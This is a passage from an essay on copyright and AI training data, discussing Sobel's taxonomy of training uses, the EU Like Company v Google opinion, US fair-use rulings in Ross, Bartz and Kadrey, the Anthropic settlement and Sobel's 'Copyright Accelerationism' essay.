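The example also leaves out the main difficulties. Someone has to set the rate, and at €6 the developer would not train, while at €1 the owners would lose out. Owners who would have refused at any price lose the right to refuse. The society also has to know whom to pay, so it needs the kind of database Senftleben described. A committee of the Indian government accepted most of these drawbacks when it proposed a mandatory licence in December 2025. Under the proposal, developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, owners could not refuse, and a central body would distribute the royalties.

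On Sobel's view, a charge on all training would be too broad, because it would make the developer of a face recogniser pay photographers for facts the photographers do not own. The Wolters Kluwer commentary mentions an alternative, a charge on systems as they come to market. This fits his categories better because it is easier by then to see that a portrait generator competes with photographers and a recogniser does not. But a general-purpose model does both kinds of work, so any split of its revenue would be a rough estimate.

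The industry mostly opposes such charges. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, asked lawmakers to keep the existing exception and avoid "blanket remuneration schemes". In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta funded, Biga (2026) defended the opt-out as a workable compromise and noted that copyright still applies to a trained system's output. That protection does little for the composer in Sobel's example, who loses work to generated tracks that copy none of her melodies.

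The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of academics, called for fair payment to authors and performers for every exploitation of their works in generative AI, including when the dataset is already licensed. The proposal addresses cases where a publisher sells a valid licence but the authors receive none of the money, a problem that Sobel's category of licensed training data obscures.

### The Court of Justice and the EU review in 2026

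The EU's highest court now has its first case about generative AI, *Like Company v Google Ireland* (C-250/25). Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news websites, claims that Google used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. A Budapest court referred four questions in April 2025, two of them about training. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026.

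Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the training questions. He saw no evidence that Google had trained on these articles, and he did not regard training as an "online use", the only kind that the press publishers' right covers (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He nevertheless added that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works. Contrary to Bersh, he also concluded that the three-step test does not call for a different reading (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He warned that some of his views on these hypothetical questions were provisional.

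Under this permission, developers may not take works from obvious pirate sites or get around technical barriers, as Cornelißen reported, and they must respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepted robots.txt as a valid opt-out, and thought a website's terms could also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them.

If the judges follow Szpunar's advice and leave the training questions unanswered, the doubt Sobel raised in 2019 about the definition of mining will remain. If a court later adopts Szpunar's view of the exception, market-encroaching training will be free unless the owner objects. Yet his reasons have much in common with Sobel's. Schrepel (2026) examined the opinion's claims about markets in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. Szpunar accepted that a market for training licences already exists, that free training would reduce licensing revenue, and that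 individual licences carry considerable transaction costs. He thought a tariff might be preferable where those costs are high. But he also wrote that copyright does not protect against competition as such, which is the main objection to Sobel's argument about generated music.

Szpunar distinguished facts from expression in the chatbot's answers, much as Sobel does. A chatbot is allowed to report the facts in an article, but its provider may infringe if the chatbot gets past a paywall or similar barrier, or if the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Like Company gave the example of a summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini had described a 25-metre pool that the article never mentioned. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), Szpunar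 thought the summary probably did not infringe.

Szpunar believed that his approach to chatbot answers would give publishers strong bargaining power. Schrepel disagreed, because Google uses the same crawlers for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may disappear from search results. This criticism concerns articles that a chatbot retrieves as it answers, and Google offers a separate opt-out for training. The criticism still shows that a right to refuse gives an owner little bargaining power if she loses her readers by using it.

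The opinion does not bind the judges. Digital Policy Alert lists the case as under deliberation, and the court has not announced a judgment date.

Another opinion by Szpunar, delivered on 19 November, bears on payment, although the case does not involve AI. A Belgian law gives authors and performers a right to payment from streaming services and content-sharing platforms even after they have transferred their exclusive rights to a producer. They cannot waive this right, and collecting societies exercise it for them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports that he found EU law does not in principle prevent a country from separating the right to authorise a use from the right to be paid for it. He objected to some details, and insisted that owners must remain able to allow a use free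 of charge and that press publishers must also remain able to refuse. A mandatory AI licence that removed the right to refuse would go further than the Belgian law, so it would probably require a change to the directive.

Such a change is at least under discussion. In July 2025 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee published a study on the subject. According to the law firm Jones Day's summary, the study found that large-scale AI training goes far beyond the mining exceptions and recommended a system based on consent, payment and transparency. By June 2026 the European Commission was gathering evidence for a review of the directive. In its response, the consumer group Euroconsumers (2026) supported keeping Articles 3 and 4. It proposed that creators be paid when AI systems earn money, and that the law not restrict the data that goes into those systems.

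## Market harm in American courts and Sobel's change of strategy, 2023 to 2026

Sobel wrote the chapter before chatbots such as ChatGPT reached the public, and general-purpose models fit its four categories badly. For example, a developer might copy a collection of novels once and train one model on it. One customer might then use the model to correct a letter, another to find the dates in a contract, and a third to write a romance novel to sell online. Only the third use threatens the market for novels, but the developer finished copying before any customer used the model.

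A court could classify training by the developer's purpose, but a company that sells a general-purpose model hopes for every use that customers will pay for. Classifying by the most common use also works poorly, because a rare use can cause most of the market harm. To take invented figures, if customers make a billion requests a month and one in 100,000 produces a romance novel for sale, the model produces 10,000 such novels a month. If one market-encroaching use is enough to make the training market-encroaching, that category includes nearly every general-purpose model trained on unlicensed books and is no longer the narrow subset Sobel described.

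In 2023 the Supreme Court held, in a dispute over Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, that the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. That supports Sobel's approach of sorting by use. Sorting helps less when one act of copying serves every use, because a court order to destroy the model would stop people from using it to correct letters as well as to write novels. A charge on particular products would leave the other uses available. General-purpose models therefore make Sobel's categories harder to apply but strengthen his case against property-style remedies.

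Scholars also disagree about whether training draws on expression. In *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production*, Oren Bracha argued that copyright should cover copying only when it gives people access to an author's expression. Nobody reads the copies in a training dataset, and the software extracts from them information about how works of a certain kind are put together, which no author owns. On this view, training does not infringe, so a developer does not need a fair use defense. Robert Brauneis argued in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* that generative models do exploit expression, since they learn from authors' choices and then produce material that competes with those authors.

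If Bracha is right, Sobel's category of market-encroaching uses is empty, because nobody listens to the copies used to train a song generator. But Bracha gives no weight to the developer's reason for choosing the works. Google, for example, chose romance novels for the richness of their language. The difficulty for Brauneis is that copyright does not protect a style or a genre, so a model can learn a great deal from authors' choices without retaining anything they own.

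### A competitor to Westlaw

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training considered a much simpler system. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. Three students from the University of Toronto founded Ross Intelligence to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractors used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passages were usually the ones that Westlaw had linked to those headnotes.

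Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in the federal district court in Delaware, mostly left the dispute for a jury in 2023. He changed his mind after studying the material more closely, and in February 2025 he ruled that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use. Ross won on the nature of the work and the amount taken but lost on purpose and market effect. On market effect, Bibas relied on Ross's plan to build a substitute for Westlaw and on the harm to a potential market for AI training data. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, quoted both points and criticised the ruling.

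On appeal, fifteen law professors, including Brauneis, supported Thomson Reuters, arguing in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025) that copying a work to build a competing product fails the fourth factor. The appeals court affirmed Bibas's decision on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026). Ross had advertised its prices as in line with Westlaw's, its executives had hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

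Ross's best argument was that its customers never saw a headnote. The judges accepted that training was arguably a slightly different use, but they focused on the finished product. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same, so the judges found the use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). Ross also cited the rulings that let programmers copy software to make their own programs work with it. The judges answered that those programmers had needed to copy, while Ross could have written its questions from some ten million free court opinions. According to Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), the court added that "ease is not a justification for copying".

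Sobel would probably find this case harder than the judges did. Ross clearly endangered Westlaw's sales, but under his test a market-encroaching use must exploit the work's expression, and customers who left Westlaw for Ross got court opinions and none of the editors' prose. That resembles Turnitin's use of student papers. Thomson Reuters could reply that a headnote's main value lies in the editor's judgement about which point matters, and that Ross trained its system on that judgement, including the links to the right passages. But an editor's view of which passage answers a question looks more like an idea than like expression. The appeals court compares the two products' purposes, so its approach can rule out some uses that Sobel's test might permit.

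The case does support Sobel's diagnosis of the originality threshold. Westlaw tells its editors to keep headnotes to 800 characters where possible and generally to follow the court's own language. The judges still found a creative spark in the editors' decisions about what to include and how to word it. Under a stricter threshold, Ross might have won before the judges reached fair use. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says in its headline that the court "gets merger wrong", referring to the rule that expression loses protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

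Ross's system did not generate text, and the appeals court stressed that it was not deciding a case about generative AI. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, also pointed out that the headnotes involved little creativity and that the two products competed more directly than a chatbot competes with a novel. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, nevertheless saw the ruling as helpful to them in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The court's method is the part of the ruling most likely to affect other cases, since a developer can no longer expect the technical step of training to count as a new purpose by itself. But a judge who looks beyond training to what a general-purpose model is used for will find many purposes.

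### Two judges on generated books

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled two days apart on language models trained on books. Both found the training highly transformative and, on the evidence before them, fair use, but they disagreed about competition from the models' output.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. The company had bought and scanned some print copies and downloaded more than seven million others from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup held that the training and scanning were fair use but that the pirated library was not. The authors argued that training would lead to many competing works, though they did not claim that Claude's answers to users copied their books. Alsup compared their argument to complaining that schools teach children to write well, and said that copyright does not protect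 authors from that sort of competition.

The same objection applies to Sobel's music example, but Alsup's comparison leaves out scale. A school trains one writer at a time, and each needs months to finish a novel, while a single model can serve millions of customers at once.

Judge Vince Chhabria made a similar point in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over Meta's Llama models, which the company had trained on books from pirate libraries. In testing, Llama never produced more than 50 words of any of their books, so readers could not use it in place of the books. Chhabria nevertheless thought that a model could harm authors by filling the market with non-infringing works. He considered this theory, market dilution, potentially decisive in many cases. Meta won because the authors had barely argued it and had offered no meaningful evidence for it.

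The US Copyright Office had set out the same theory a month earlier, in a pre-publication report on generative AI training. It reasoned that if thousands of generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones the model trained on. The Office admitted that the theory was untested. It relied on the wording of the fourth factor, which refers to a use's effect on the market for a work and does not specify that the effect must come from copied passages.

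Market dilution closely resembles Sobel's market-encroaching use, but it is a narrower legal argument. Sobel argued against his song generator both because its purpose was expressive and because it would take customers from composers. Chhabria accepted only something like the second point. He thought enough lost sales could defeat fair use even when the copying had a highly transformative purpose.

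He also expected the harm to vary between books. Readers who want a famous writer's novel will probably not accept a generated one, while an unknown author of spy stories may never get noticed. The same training run could therefore be market-encroaching for the unknown author and harmless to the famous one. This does not fit easily into Sobel's scheme, which puts each use in one category or the other, but it does fit Sobel's more general point that copyright should intervene only where the market is at risk.

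Market harm is also hard to prove. A novelist can show that generated books are selling, but Meta could answer that leaving her one book out of the training data would have changed nothing. The fourth fair use factor partly addresses this, because courts applying it consider what would happen if the challenged conduct became widespread, so the small contribution of any one book matters less. Plaintiffs would still need to show that adding unlicensed copyrighted books to public-domain and licensed ones makes the model a better competitor.

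The judges also disagreed about lost licence fees. Bibas counted harm to a potential market for training data against Ross. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count such fees, and Chhabria gave the same reason as Lemley and Casey, that the argument is circular. Sobel's 2017 argument about a market for training data therefore failed in the two book cases, though his argument about competing output persuaded Chhabria.

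### What Anthropic paid for

Anthropic won on training but still faced a trial over the pirated copies. It settled, and on 20 July 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved a payment of $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Authors or publishers had filed claims for about 91% of the books, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

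Statutory damages for 482,000 books could have ranged from about $362 million to more than $72 billion. A company facing that range has a strong reason to settle even if it expects to do well at trial. The settlement covered only books that their owners had registered with the Copyright Office in time, a small fraction of the seven million files. This formality therefore determined which owners were paid, much as Sobel had wanted formalities to separate works that need protection from works that do not.

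The class action also weakens Sobel's claim that paying for countless works requires a new legal scheme, because one group of lawyers negotiated for hundreds of thousands of books. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. However, the money was for piracy rather than training. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys and scans one copy of each book owes nothing more for training, even to the novelists whose sales Sobel worried about. The ruling is consistent with Sobel's comparison to a pirated album only in its treatment of the download.

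### "Copyright Accelerationism"

Sobel had changed his strategy by the time of these rulings. In December 2023 he posted a draft of "Copyright Accelerationism", an essay for a symposium issue of the *Chicago-Kent Law Review*. The essay is about what people who want freer access to culture should do while AI companies are asking for an exemption, whereas "A Taxonomy of Training Data" was about how the law should treat different kinds of machine learning. Sobel (2025) also lists a February 2024 article in *The Economist*, "Don't Give AI Free Access to Work Denied to Humans".

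Many of those people had spent years opposing film studios and record companies, and they defended fair use for AI out of the same habit. Sobel thought they would win very little. Christopher Buccafusco, who reviewed the essay for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, quotes his warning that "a rising tide for AI would not lift all boats". A court could excuse an AI company for copying books to train a model without reconsidering the ruling against Texaco, whose scientists photocopied journal articles for their own research. The scientists would still have to pay to copy articles that the company could copy for training.

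Sobel therefore proposed that courts instead apply copyright to AI as strictly as they apply it to people. He argued that training would then become so risky that the industry would need Congress to change the law, and that reformers should withhold their support unless the change also helped human readers. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI start-ups, had warned that copyright liability would upset a decade of investment. Sobel answered that the investors might have made a bad bet, and asked what they would offer in return for a rescue.

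The strategy relies on automatic protection and the low originality threshold, rules that Sobel had blamed for the conflict in the chapter and treated as faults to repair. In the essay he used them as leverage, along with copyright's long duration and the limits of fair use. He still disapproved of these rules, but wanted strict enforcement to make them unworkable so that legislators would have to replace them.

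This is hard to reconcile with the chapter, in which Sobel welcomed the EU's text and data mining exception. The exception permits automated analysis but does nothing for a person who wants to read, so it is close to the kind of concession an accelerationist would refuse. The two positions can share a goal, since Sobel liked the exception because it worked as a formality, and an accelerationist might accept formalities that applied to every use. But once developers have their own exception, they have little reason to campaign for anyone else's, so the EU gave up in 2019 the bargaining power that Sobel wanted American reformers to keep.

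The chapter and the essay also differ on the purpose of copyright. In the chapter, Sobel would let owners charge for uses that endanger the market for their expression. Human reading usually falls within that market, so the scheme would not help the Texaco scientists, who wanted articles that publishers were ready to license. In the essay, he treated human engagement with books and music as central, and objected to a law that opens works to machines while restricting their circulation among people. Someone could hold both views by wanting cheaper access for readers and payment from competing systems, but the chapter's categories do not cover how much readers should pay.

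### Doubts about the strategy

Buccafusco called the essay creative and provocative, and thought every scholar of intellectual property should read it. He also thought it gave fairly little detail about which reforms would achieve its aims and how its supporters would put pressure on the companies. He noted that Sobel admitted these limits and did not regard success as certain.

The American cases make the second gap look serious. Ross closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, five years before the appeals court ruled against it. Strict enforcement of copyright had destroyed a small start-up that was in no position to win reforms for anyone. Anthropic, which could afford to pay, settled for $1.5 billion without seeking a change in the law for human readers. Sobel could answer that neither case created the pressure he had in mind, since Anthropic won on training and Ross was only one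 company. But if courts ruled against training in general, the largest developers could license what they needed or lobby for an exemption limited to AI. That exemption would be easier to win than a reform of all copyright, because publishers would have less to lose from it.

*Copyright Ma(r)ximalism!*, a post on the Indian blog SpicyIP, raised a related doubt. Its author found the proposal tempting because India had just blocked Sci-Hub, a pirate library that gives researchers without expensive subscriptions access to scientific papers. Sobel's question about why machines should get privileges that human readers lack seemed especially apt after the block. But the plan relies on a powerful AI lobby, and the author doubted that foreign technology companies would press for changes that help Indian readers. Student and political movements might do so instead, but they might not form or succeed,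 and India could then end up with stricter copyright and no reform.

The Indian government committee's December 2025 proposal gives that doubt some support. Its mandatory licence would help developers and pay owners, but it would not help a researcher who cannot afford a journal.
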